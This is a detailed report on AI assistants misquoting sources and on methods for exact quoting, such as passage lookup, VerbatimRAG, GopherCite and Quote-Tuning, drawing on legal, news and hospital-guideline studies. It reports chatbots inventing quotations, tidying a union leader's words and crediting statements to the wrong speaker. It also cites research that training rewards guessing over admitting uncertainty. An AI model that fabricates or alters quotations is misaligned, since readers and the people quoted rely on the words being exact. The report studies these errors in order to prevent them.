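| Words in the assistant's quotation | Words in the source or the original speech |
|---|---|
| Union members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" (Perplexity) | They can't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" |
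| "EU membership criteria remain unmet" (Perplexity, on Türkiye) | "EU membership criteria are not up for negotiation" |
| "stupid trade war" (ChatGPT, quoting Justin Trudeau) | "It's a very stupid thing to do" |

The explanations below are inferences from the wording, since the journalists couldn't see how the assistants had produced it.

The simplest cause is quoting from memory. Without the source passage in its input, the model has only what it learned in training. That may be enough for a famous sentence, but for a page of a 1992 appeal decision, the model may have learned only the subject of the case, or nothing at all. It still generates text after the citation, and in a legal brief the most likely sentence is one that supports the lawyer's argument. This would explain why May's false quotations suited his clients so well. Lawyers therefore have good reason to look up a quotation that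 fits their argument perfectly.

The EBU report also cites OpenAI research suggesting that models guess because training and tests reward guessing over expressing uncertainty. Until someone checks it, an invented quotation looks more helpful than a reply that the text is unavailable.

Radio-Canada's evaluator found that several news outlets had reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, with only the word "stupid" in quotation marks. ChatGPT probably produced the Trudeau quotation by combining his word with the reporters' description and attributing the whole phrase to him.

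Perplexity seems to have tidied the union quotation. It replaced "savage" with "drastic" and "cuts" with "reductions", which makes the union leader sound less angry. It also changed "mitigation" to "compensation". Mitigation could include phasing in the cuts or offering other jobs, whereas compensation usually means money. The same thing can happen when somebody asks a model to polish a draft that already contains quotations, as may have happened to Mostafavi. Charlotin's database names Grammarly, a writing tool, among other programs, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) concludes that even automated proofreading carries some risk.

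A model can also put quotation marks around its own paraphrase. The altered union quotation appeared under the heading "Key Quotes", alongside a statement credited to Birmingham City Council that the BBC couldn't find anywhere. Once an answer has that heading, the model needs quotations to put under it. An instruction such as "support every point with a quotation" could have the same effect if one of the points has no supporting passage. The model should therefore have permission to say it found no suitable passage.

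A model given the source text doesn't need to quote from memory, but it can still blend or tidy the text. Legal research tools that retrieve documents gave false answers 17–33% of the time in a study published in 2025, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That figure covers false statements of every kind, and the tools have changed since. In the guideline test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, claude-opus-5 copied every quotation correctly, which shows how much better a strong model can do with the right pages in its input.

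### Why quotation marks make the error worse

Readers know that a paraphrase is somebody's interpretation, but quotation marks imply that somebody has checked the words, so readers feel safe relying on every one of them. For example, the legal dispute over Kevin Powell's Miranda warning depended on the difference between talking to a lawyer "before" questioning and having one present during it, and a false quotation could have settled that question by accident.

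A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can punish a lawyer who made none. Nobody signs a chatbot's answer, so readers have to check it themselves, and they usually don't. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

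A false quotation also harms the person or organisation it names. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The union leader Sharon Graham might have to defend a demand for compensation she hadn't made.

A false quotation is easier to detect than a false paraphrase. Mooty found May's false quotations by searching for the words. If an assistant runs such a search before it answers, or has ordinary software copy the words from the stored source, readers can rely on what they already assume, that words in quotation marks appear in the source.

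### Exact words that mislead

A text search can't show whether an accurate quotation is misleading. For example, after the sentence in *Nishimatsu* about what a defendant admits by defaulting, the court adds that the defendant doesn't admit conclusions of law, or facts that the plaintiff hasn't properly alleged. If someone who ignored a lawsuit asks an assistant whether the case is now lost, and the assistant quotes only the earlier sentence, they may give up even though the complaint might be too weak to support a judgment.

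Quoting a dissent as the court's ruling is worse, because it can tell the reader the opposite of what the court decided. The US Supreme Court upheld the warning on the Tampa police form, but Justice Stevens dissented, writing that the form "entirely omitted an essential element" of Powell's rights. An assistant could quote that line as the ruling, link to the official text, and pass any check of the wording. It could make a similar mistake by quoting a judge's summary of one side's argument when the judge goes on to reject it.

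News answers can mislead in the same way. ChatGPT correctly quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of the minerals deal with the United States as "balanced and fair", but credited the words to President Zelensky. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were reporting. It also altered the quotation, but an exact copy would have been almost as misleading, because the reader could not have known that the speaker was joking.

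*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), from the nonprofit Free Law Project, describes three checks for a legal citation. The project's free lookup tool shows whether the case exists. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether the case is still good law. This second check is needed because even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that another court has set aside. The third check is a careful reading of the case, the only way to tell whether it supports the point it is cited for.

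An assistant can make that reading easier. When it quotes a court, it should name the judge, say whether the passage comes from the majority or a dissent, and include any sentence that limits the rule. Software can add the first two automatically if the stored text records who wrote each opinion. Finding the limiting sentence is harder, because it may be several pages from the quoted passage.

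## Systems that select source text instead of rewriting it

Deterministic quoting, in which the model picks the passage and software copies it, is the surest way to prevent a false quotation. Matt Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described the technique in 2024. They wanted doctors and patients to be able to trust a quotation without checking the source.

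### The algorithm on a five-line label

Suppose the descaler's label has gained two lines, and software has stored it as five numbered passages.

| Number | Passage |
|---|---|
| 1 | Do not mix with bleach or with any product that contains bleach. |
| 2 | Mixing releases a toxic gas. |
| 3 | If you breathe in fumes, leave the room at once. |
| 4 | Do not use on: |
| 5 | marble, limestone or enamel. |

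A user writes, "I used this with bleach and now I'm coughing." The system answers in four steps.

1. Software puts the five numbered passages and her message into the model's input.
2. The model returns the numbers 2 and 3, with a comment of its own: "You may have breathed in a toxic gas."
3. Software looks up passages 2 and 3 in the database. If the model had returned 9, the lookup would have failed and the software would have rejected the quotation.
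4. The screen shows the two passages in a coloured box, with a link to the label. The model's comment appears outside the box in ordinary type.

The model can't change "leave the room" to "open a window", because it never supplies the words in the box.

Invetech's version labels each passage with a reference string, such as a document title and section heading, instead of a bare number. It also prompts the model to write out the quotation after the reference, but the software replaces that quotation with the stored text. An advantage of reference strings is that a garbled one will usually match nothing, whereas a wrong number will usually fetch some other passage.

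*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), an early test of line numbers at a London hospital, includes an example of how a wrong number could mislead. In a sample exchange, a doctor asks how to define a hypertensive emergency. Line 0 of the guideline defines it as severe high blood pressure with new or worsening organ damage. Line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which is severe high blood pressure without organ damage. The sample reply is "1", so the software would have shown the doctor an exact quotation of the wrong definition, though the "1" may be a mistake made while preparing the example for print.

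### What the coloured box guarantees

The words in the box always match the stored text, but the stored text may differ from the original document. For the 2025 hospital test, the researchers converted PDF guidelines to text with character-recognition software and then corrected the errors by hand. If "1.5 mg" had lost its decimal point and nobody had noticed, the box would have shown "15 mg" to every doctor who asked about that dose.

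Splitting the source in the wrong place can also make a quotation misleading. If another user asks whether the descaler is suitable for marble and the model returns only passage 5, "marble, limestone or enamel" looks like a list of suitable surfaces. Whoever prepares the label should store passages 4 and 5 as one. Invetech recommends boundaries that make sense to the reader and warns that preparing and splitting the source is often the slowest part of the work. The researchers at the London hospital dealt with the loss of context by putting the section heading at the start of every line.

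The box doesn't guarantee that the model chose well. If the model had returned only passage 2 to the user who was coughing, she would have learned about the gas but not that she should leave the room. The guarantee also doesn't cover the model's comment or the accuracy of the label. If the collection holds several revisions of a document under one title, the software may fetch an old one, so each revision needs its own reference.

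Invetech tested the technique on 60 questions, using ChatGPT 4 with and without it. None of the quotations in the box was altered, because the design prevents it. Invented content outside the box fell from 12% of answers to 2%, or from about seven answers to one. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92% and the share of questions answered from 83% to 88%, differences of about one and three answers. The version with the technique also had different instructions and shorter passages, so even a real improvement might have little to do with the lookup.

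Models copy better now than they did in 2024. In the heart and diabetes guideline test, claude-opus-5 made no copying errors, so a lookup would have corrected nothing. A lookup is still worthwhile for long clauses and for the small models that hospitals run on their own computers. It also lets an organisation tell an auditor that the model can't alter a quotation, rather than that it rarely does. But as copying improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will be bad choices of passage, which a lookup doesn't correct.

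### When the model copies and software corrects it

Numbered passages are too coarse if the answer is half a sentence. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes a method in which the model copies the text it selects, and software then replaces the copy with the closest match in the source. The paper notes that this also works with models that developers can access only over the internet. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a similar correction for criminal-court opinions. Gemini 2.0 Flash occasionally altered special characters and uncommon legal terms, and aligning its output with the original opinion removed these errors.

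The software has to identify which passage the model was copying. If a contract repeats a clause with only "Seller" changed to "Buyer", a slightly garbled copy could match the wrong clause. Sometimes the output doesn't correspond to any single passage. In an example in *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speech, but it returned sentences that matched parts of the passage and weren't next to each other in the transcript. The safest response to a poor match is to show no quotation.

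Zhang, Gao and colleagues developed CopyGen after finding that models sometimes stop copying early. As the model writes, CopyGen controls when copying starts, how long a stretch of the source to propose, and how much of that stretch to accept. An answer can then mix exact copies with new text, but the developer needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't offer.

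### VerbatimRAG and the sentence above the quotation

VerbatimRAG is an open-source system that combines exact quotations with framing written by a language model. One component marks the relevant sentences in the source, the model drafts a template with gaps, and the system inserts the marked sentences into the gaps. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) used it in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* to answer questions based on patients' hospital records.

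One example from Kovács and colleagues explains why a patient had an emergency operation on a ruptured aorta. The model's template begins, "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three exact sentences from the record follow. The first two describe the rupture and the operation, but the third describes a wound that is healing well apart from a very small open area. A doctor is unlikely to mistake a healing wound for a reason to operate, but the same fault would be dangerous if the model put "Safe to take with:" above an exact list of drugs to avoid. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the templates can introduce errors.

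The competition they entered limited answers to 75 words. When a filled template was too long, the system had a model rewrite it, so some answers were no longer verbatim. In the aorta example, the shortened version replaced the sentence about the wound with "See also: |8|", so a reader would have to look up sentence 8 to learn about the small open area.

Researchers usually score such systems by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected text that belongs in the ideal answer, and recall is the share of the ideal answer that the system selected. F1 combines them:

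F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the ideal answer from the descaler's label is passage 3, and the model selects passages 2 and 3. Recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Now suppose the ideal answer is passages 2 and 3, and the model selects only passage 2. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is again 0.67. The first answer includes an unnecessary sentence about gas, while the second omits the instruction to leave the room. F1 doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it is a poor guide to safety unless someone also checks recall.

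On the hospital records, VerbatimRAG found 57% of the sentences that experts had marked as essential, and 48% of the sentences it cited were essential. The organisers' comparison system, which used a larger model, found only 22% of the essential sentences, but 72% of the sentences it cited were essential. VerbatimRAG had the better overall score, 42.0 compared with 30.7.

The 2026 version for research papers was no better at finding all the relevant text. Recski and colleagues had several models mark the useful words in 100 retrieved passages, 53 of which weren't relevant to the question. A small model they trained for the task had the best F1, 0.54, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.45. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged it to select whole paragraphs, reached a recall of 0.73 but a precision of only 0.34. The small model was also better at selecting nothing, leaving 60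 passages unmarked compared with Mistral's 35.

These scores partly reflect how hard it is to define the right answer. The researchers marked the passages themselves, and in one case they reduced about 4,700 characters to a single 92-character sentence. Another reader might have kept a paragraph. The test used just 20 questions and included none of the strongest commercial models.

### Commercial features that point to a source

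Several companies offer features that link an answer to its sources, but the user often still reads the model's own wording. Anthropic launched one, Citations, in January 2025. Willison (2025) observed in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that developers would have to do quite a bit of assembly to get the value out of it.

According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Citations* feature uses software to split each document into sentences, and the model returns pointers to the ones it relies on. The software then converts the pointers into the source's words and their location. Anthropic has described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The cited words could go straight into a coloured box.

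But the pointers accompany sentences that the model has written. In the documentation's example, the model writes "the grass is green" and the cited source reads "The grass is green." With a drug dose the two might differ, and a hurried user may read only the model's version. A developer who wants the safety of deterministic quoting should display the cited text prominently and check that the answer contains citations. It may contain few or none if the prompt is only for structured data. Developers can also divide the source into passages themselves, which would keep "Do not use on:" together with "marble".

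When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, it quoted a customer whose source errors and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to 0%. The announcement gives no details of how the customer measured this.

Citations in OpenAI's file search give only the file's name, its ID and a number called an index, with no text from the file. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, an OpenAI engineer called Steve explained that the index marks the place in the answer where the citation belongs. A developer could easily mistake it for a position in the source. Google's *File search* can also give the page number, which helps a reader who is willing to open the file.

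By default, Microsoft's Azure AI Search returns raw passages from the documents, but a developer can instead have a model write an answer with reference numbers. A separate feature, described in Microsoft's *Return a semantic answer in Azure AI Search*, picks out a passage that reads like an answer, without writing any new text. It returns nothing if no passage meets its confidence threshold. In Microsoft's example, the question is how clouds form, and the passage returned ends with a remark about air descending "over the river". The passage doesn't say which river, so that remark makes little sense outside its original page.

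An answer can cite the correct source and still drop a critical qualifier or, as Air Canada's chatbot did, reverse the source's meaning. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that search the web, scores citations on five levels because a simple "supported" or "not supported" would hide important differences.

### Four ways to select from a hospital guideline

The most detailed comparison of these methods is SafeLLM, the June 2026 study of guidelines in England. Ive and colleagues wrote 96 questions about acute care at University College London Hospital, such as when a patient with pancreatitis needs intensive care. For each question, a model picked one guideline from a list, then used one of four methods to select the answer. If it picked the wrong guideline, everything it quoted could be exact but irrelevant.

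| Method | Instruction to the model | Who supplies the final words |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copy the fewest lines that fully answer the question | The model |
| Line numbers | Select as many relevant lines as possible, and include a line when unsure | Software |
| Safety labels | Copy the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, and label each as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical | The model |
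| Draft first | Answer from memory, then have a second model copy as many guideline sentences as possible that support, extend or correct the draft | The model |

Only the line-number method guarantees exact words. The other three rely on the model following an instruction to copy exactly, and none of the study's automatic measures checks whether it did.

The researchers compared each answer with a reference answer that clinicians had assembled from guideline lines. The scores below are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that a hospital can run itself. Precision and recall here are measured in words.

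| Method | Average length in words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Line numbers | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Safety labels | 45 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Draft first | 118 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Calculating F1 from the table's precision and recall gives a slightly higher value than the one reported, probably because the researchers calculated F1 for each question and then averaged the scores.

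Using line numbers gave higher recall than copying, but the answers were more than twice as long, and almost half their words weren't in the reference. With a second open model, from the Qwen family, recall also rose, from 0.81 to 0.90, while F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.68.

In the tables, direct copying had the highest precision and F1 of the four methods with both models, which contradicts the abstract's statement that all the approaches outperformed it. Safety labels also had lower recall than copying, so they had no advantage on any of the three measures for these questions.

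The prompts probably explain part of the difference in results between copying text and returning line numbers. The copying prompt asked for the fewest lines, while the line-number prompt asked for as many relevant lines as possible, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of returning numbers from the effect of asking for more text. The methods section describes the line-number task as finding the "minimal set", which contradicts the printed prompt.

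The group's 2025 test did ask for the minimum, but a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, still included too much. It selected every line the researchers considered relevant, but on average only 43% of the lines it selected were relevant. A stronger model might follow the instruction more closely, and it would be easy to run both methods again with the same instruction.

### How clinicians judged the answers

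Three clinicians, all authors of SafeLLM, rated the answers from the line-number and safety-label methods against the original guidelines.

| Completeness | Line numbers | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The method designed for safety had a major omission in 16 of the 96 answers. Its prompt included instructions to select safety-critical sentences and to keep the set as small as possible, and the second instruction can evidently outweigh the first. For example, when asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the model left out the drug that protects the stomach during treatment, the advice on side effects in the gut, and the cardiology follow-up.

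Finding no major omissions in 96 answers is encouraging, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%. If *p* is the true rate and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no major omissions is (1 − *p*)^96, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. The clinicians also judged four of the line-number answers irrelevant to the question. These answers presumably left out what the doctor needed, even if the clinicians recorded the fault under another heading.

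The ratings are somewhat subjective. On 12 questions that all three clinicians rated, they were unanimous about completeness in six and about relevance in only three. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as "just right" and "minor addition", so they cast less doubt on the gap in major omissions.

The clinicians didn't rate copying. Its average length and recall were close to those of the safety-label method, so it might have had a similar number of major omissions, although in the pericarditis example it left out only the cardiology follow-up. Without ratings, nobody can say whether its much shorter answers were good enough for a doctor, which is what a hospital would most need to know before choosing line numbers.

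### Longer guidelines change the result

The hospital guidelines averaged about 750 words. Ive and colleagues also tested the methods on cancer-care guidelines from Somerset, which averaged about 3,150 words, and on national guidelines from NICE, which averaged about 5,200.

On the Somerset guidelines, the draft-first method had the highest word recall, 0.64, compared with 0.57 for line numbers and 0.53 for copying. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. All the scores were lower than at the London hospital, partly because the Somerset clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, so even a perfect selection from the guideline would lose marks for different wording.

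For the NICE guidelines, the researchers used 500 questions that a model had generated and people had reviewed, and ran them on three other models.

| Model | Copying: recall (words) | Line numbers: recall (words) | Draft first: recall (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 (66) | 0.89 (223) | 0.90 (147) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 (69) | 0.94 (441) | 0.92 (193) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 (46) | 0.85 (225) | 0.91 (96) |

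Using line numbers now raised recall by only about two to five percentage points over copying, and the answers were three to six times as long. Drafting first usually found more of the reference answer in fewer words. The paper reports that drafting first had the highest recall across all three models. This is true for medical terms, such as drugs and symptoms, but when all words are counted, line numbers had higher recall with GPT-5-mini.

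The researchers suggest that a draft helps because it indicates what the second model should look for in a long document. A badly wrong draft might lead the second model to the wrong section. The method also no longer guarantees exact words, though a developer could easily restore that guarantee by having the second model return line numbers.

Another option is to search for the relevant sections first and select lines only from those. On the Somerset guidelines, this raised word recall for the line-number method from 0.57 to 0.65. On the NICE guidelines, it cut the text from about 5,200 words to 835, but recall of medical terms fell to about 0.72, from a range of 0.85 to 0.94, apparently because the search discarded passages that the models would otherwise have found. The word scores for this NICE test are unusable because they are identical to those for the full guidelines, probably through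 a copying error.

Clinicians did not rate the answers from the longer guidelines. The finding of no major omissions therefore applies only to short guidelines, where an answer that includes extra text is still quick to read.

### Choosing between a complete answer and a short one

Selecting too many lines is better than selecting too few, as long as people still read the result, because doctors can skip an unnecessary line but can't see one that the model has left out. In a 441-word answer, doctors may miss an important line, which has the same effect on the patient as leaving it out.

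A hospital could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance which lines belong together. If a pharmacist links the stomach-protecting drug to the pericarditis treatment in the stored guideline, software can show both whenever the model selects one. The model can then keep its answer short without having to identify every dependency. The screen could show the selected lines first and let the reader open the surrounding section with one tap. This wouldn't help if the model picked the wrong guideline, but it would make omissions from the right one easier to spot.

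In the 2025 test, junior doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions in the hospital's files, while the chatbot took 34. The chatbot's time covers typing the questions and waiting for the replies, but apparently not reading them. Doctors also found major omissions in 2 of 55 evaluations, although the automatic test had shown perfect recall. The automatic test ran each request five times, whereas the doctors saw the result of only one run.

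Those doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen the lines, so the researchers showed two of the doctors a related model's written reasoning. The two doctors rated it very good in 13 of 18 evaluations and found minor flaws in four and a major flaw in one. Such an explanation belongs outside the coloured box because the model wrote it.

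## Training an assistant to quote when it should, and testing it

Software can guarantee the words of a quotation, but the model still has to recognise that a question calls for one. Suppose a tenant asks, "Can I leave in June?" and the answer depends on this clause in an invented lease:

> The tenant may end this lease by giving at least 60 days' notice in writing. This right does not apply during the first six months.

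A good assistant recognises that the tenant should see the clause. It quotes both sentences, because the exception could rule out June, and then explains what they mean for this tenant without contradicting them. A model can have one of these skills and lack the others. It might copy text exactly when asked for a quotation but never offer one, or it might quote the whole clause and then contradict it by saying that a phone call will do.

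Published training methods mostly improve how well a model chooses and copies supporting text. They give it little or no practice in deciding whether to quote, and they only partly check its explanations.

### GopherCite: a quotation in every answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the results, and writes a short answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages.

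To get training examples, the researchers showed Gopher a few sample answers and had it write tens of thousands more. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. After training on about 5,000 good examples, the largest model copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time. The researchers could guarantee exact copies with constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that continue a passage in the source.

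Raters also compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one they preferred. A smaller model, called a reward model, learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict these choices. In the usual form of this method, the reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a human rater prefers, and a two-point lead raises an answer's chance to 88%. The researchers had GopherCite write up to 64 answers to a question and showed only the one with the highest score. They also used reinforcement learning to train it to write high-scoring answers more often.

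On 115 factual questions, raters found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 50% when the model gave its first answer without help from the reward model. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, the figures were 67% and 36%. When GopherCite could reply "I don't know" to the lowest-scoring third of questions, the best version's results rose to about 90% on factual questions and 80% on those needing an explanation.

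Menick and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so that it would score only what a user would see. But for the tenant's question, the sentence about 60 days' notice would seem to fully support "Yes, if you give 60 days' notice in writing". A reward model that isn't given the next sentence can't penalise GopherCite for leaving it out.

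GopherCite also never had to decide whether to quote, because its format required a quotation in every answer. If it had no good quotation, it could only decline to answer.

### Quote-Tuning: a reward for matching Wikipedia

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, replaced the human raters with a program. Their method, Quote-Tuning, trains a model to repeat text that it learned from Wikipedia, without giving it the article. The program scores an answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that appear in Wikipedia:

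score = matching sequences ÷ all sequences in the answer.

The researchers had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write several answers to each of 20,000 questions. For each question, they looked for two answers of similar length with clearly different scores. They then trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one by direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

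loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) − ln(p₂ ÷ q₂)]), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

Here p₁ is the probability the model in training gives the preferred answer, and q₁ is the probability the original model gave it. p₂ and q₂ are the same probabilities for the rejected answer, and β controls how strongly the difference between the two answers counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected answer, the bracket becomes ln 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

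Training raised the average score from 34.9% to 54.5%. Telling the original model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised the score to 36.2%. Training also raised the score on a different kind of question, from a Reddit forum, from 26.8% to 41.4%. The model's results on four general tests fell by less than two points each.

In one example, the researchers asked who had won the NBA's most valuable player award most often. The original model named LeBron James, "with 4 championships", followed by Bill Russell with five awards. The retrained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who won it six times, and its wording largely matched Wikipedia's. It didn't put quotation marks around the copied words, so a reader would need software to see which parts were exact.

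The score has a serious weakness for legal and safety text, because a quotation that stops too early can still get a perfect score. If the lease were in the reference collection, an answer that quoted its first sentence but left out the exception would score 100%, since every sequence of 25 characters in it would match. Zhang, Marone and colleagues leave the completeness of quotations to future work. They also note that their score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

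Quote-Tuning rewards copying regardless of the question, so it doesn't teach a model when to paraphrase. It also relies on text memorized in training, so it doesn't help with a private lease that wasn't in the training data.

### Making a quotation long enough to stand alone

More recent work is more precise about where a quotation should start and stop. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims for citations with no irrelevant words but enough text to verify the answer. In its example, someone asks when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The relevant sentence gives the year, 1981, but calls the place only "the reef" and goes on to list the threats to it. The paper's rules cut the list and add the earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef.

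The researchers annotated 800 examples in this way, half of which needed more than one piece of text. They trained a model on such examples to judge quality, and used it to filter a larger set that other models had generated. This approach is closer to what legal and safety text needs, because the annotators had to ask what a reader would miss. For the lease, they would also need a rule to include any exception that could change the answer, even if the question doesn't mention it. Otherwise a model that has learned to be concise might cut the sentence about the first six months.

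Such an omission would barely affect some of their measures. One of these compares the set of words in the model's citation with the set in the human version. If the human version has 30 different words and the model drops only "not", precision is 1, recall is 29/30 and F1 is about 0.98.

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks claims by entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The system drafts an answer, and a separate model discards any statement that the cited passages don't entail. The system also answers the question from each useful passage separately and checks those statements too. A language model then combines everything that passed.

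This helps with the explanation, since a claim that the tenant can give notice by phone should fail the check. But the final step rewrites statements after the checks, so it could introduce a new error. The checks also test only whether the source supports the answer, so they can catch a claim that goes beyond the clause, but a true answer that leaves out half of it will pass.

### Did the cited text produce the answer?

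A model may answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, so an accurate citation can be misleading about how the model reached its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one.

The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, over a full stop. They then replaced some of the model's internal values in one run with values from the other and checked whether this preference changed. A match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences. The model may therefore cite a document because the document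 mentions the right name, even if the model didn't use it to find the answer.

When the researchers amplified the parts of the model that promoted citing, they restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out. This suggests that these parts help cause the model to cite. But the main experiments used one small model, short factual questions and citation markers, so larger models that quote long clauses may work differently.

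A developer can test for the same problem without looking inside a model. The developer changes 60 days to 75 in a test copy of the lease and asks the question again. If the assistant still explains that the tenant needs to give 60 days' notice, it isn't using the clause, even if it quotes the new number correctly. The study of altered radiology reports used much the same method.

### Behaviour guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic

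AI companies also publish guidelines on how their general-purpose models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), says that OpenAI trains its models on these principles but that the models don't yet fully follow them.

The Spec lists incorrect medication doses among the errors a model might make. It suggests ways to limit the harm, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to make their own decisions, but quoting the source isn't one of them. For legal, medical and financial questions, the model should provide information with a short disclaimer and leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. That rule doesn't specify whether the information should be in the source's words. Another rule permits the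 model to translate, paraphrase or summarise sensitive text that a user supplies, but doesn't specify when a paraphrase would be unsafe.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. None of the summaries mentions when to quote a source, although they refer to small edits without describing them.

Developers can fill this gap with their own instructions, which rank above those of users. If a lender tells the model always to show the official notice, a borrower who asks for "just the gist" should still see the notice. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has required metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The assistant politely says it can't use miles and gives the distance in kilometres. The lender's assistant could likewise explain that it has to show the notice, and give the gist after it.

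Where the developer puts the source text also matters, because by default the model should keep the exact wording of a developer's instructions private. A shop that pastes its returns policy into those instructions could end up with an assistant that describes the policy but refuses to quote it. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts the model may share.

If the policy comes from a search tool instead, the model can quote it but normally doesn't have to follow any commands in it. A notice that begins "Always reproduce this text in full" may therefore have no effect unless the developer repeats the command.

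The Spec's preferred tone can also weaken instructions. In its model answer to someone whose kitchen smells strongly of gas, the assistant writes that "you might consider leaving the area immediately". The assistant has no document to quote in that example, but if it explained the descaler label in the same tone, it would turn "leave the room at once" into a suggestion.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general models and notes that some of its specialised ones don't fully fit the document. An organisation that uses a specialised model therefore can't assume the general guidelines apply. It is safer to write down which texts the assistant must quote and then test whether it quotes them.

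### Copyright and the "recitation" stop

Copyright gives AI companies a reason to discourage long quotations. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to respect creators' rights and gave song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article as examples. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thought the two examples differed in important ways. A lease or a statutory notice differs from both, but a model that has learned to avoid long quotations may avoid quoting those too.

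Google also uses a filter, which can stop an answer from its Gemini interface partway through and give the reason as "RECITATION". In Google Cloud documentation for an older software library, this means that the system has flagged the response for "unauthorized citations". The Gemini documentation, which Halas quotes in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, refers to potential copyright violations. Halas was trying to translate text from their own website, and every source the filter listed was a page on that site.

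The filter has also interrupted work on legal documents. Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes an assistant that analyses contracts, leases and court reports its users upload. The filter kept cutting off answers, and users saw only a generic error. In *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search*, a developer reports that the same question about their own files triggered the filter every time. Another, in *Encountering the finishReason*, wanted exact transcriptions of documents they had permission to use and said so in the prompt, but the filter still blocked the output.

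These complaints come from Google's forums, so they can't establish how often the stop occurs, but they show that the filter can't reliably identify who has the right to copy a text. By contrast, OpenAI's rule on text that users supply tells the model to assume that users have the necessary rights.

Someone replied to Halas that there was no way to bypass the filter, but suggested raising the temperature to make the output "more creative". That might help with a translation, but it would defeat the purpose of a quotation. Daniel asked whether telling the model to paraphrase would help. It might well reduce the number of stops, but users would lose the exact wording, which they may need.

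A partial answer is dangerous too. If the filter interrupts the lease clause after its first sentence, the tenant sees the right but not the exception. The software should discard an interrupted quotation and link to the document instead. Deterministic quoting should avoid most of these interruptions, because the model returns only a passage number, so its output contains no long copied text for the filter to detect.

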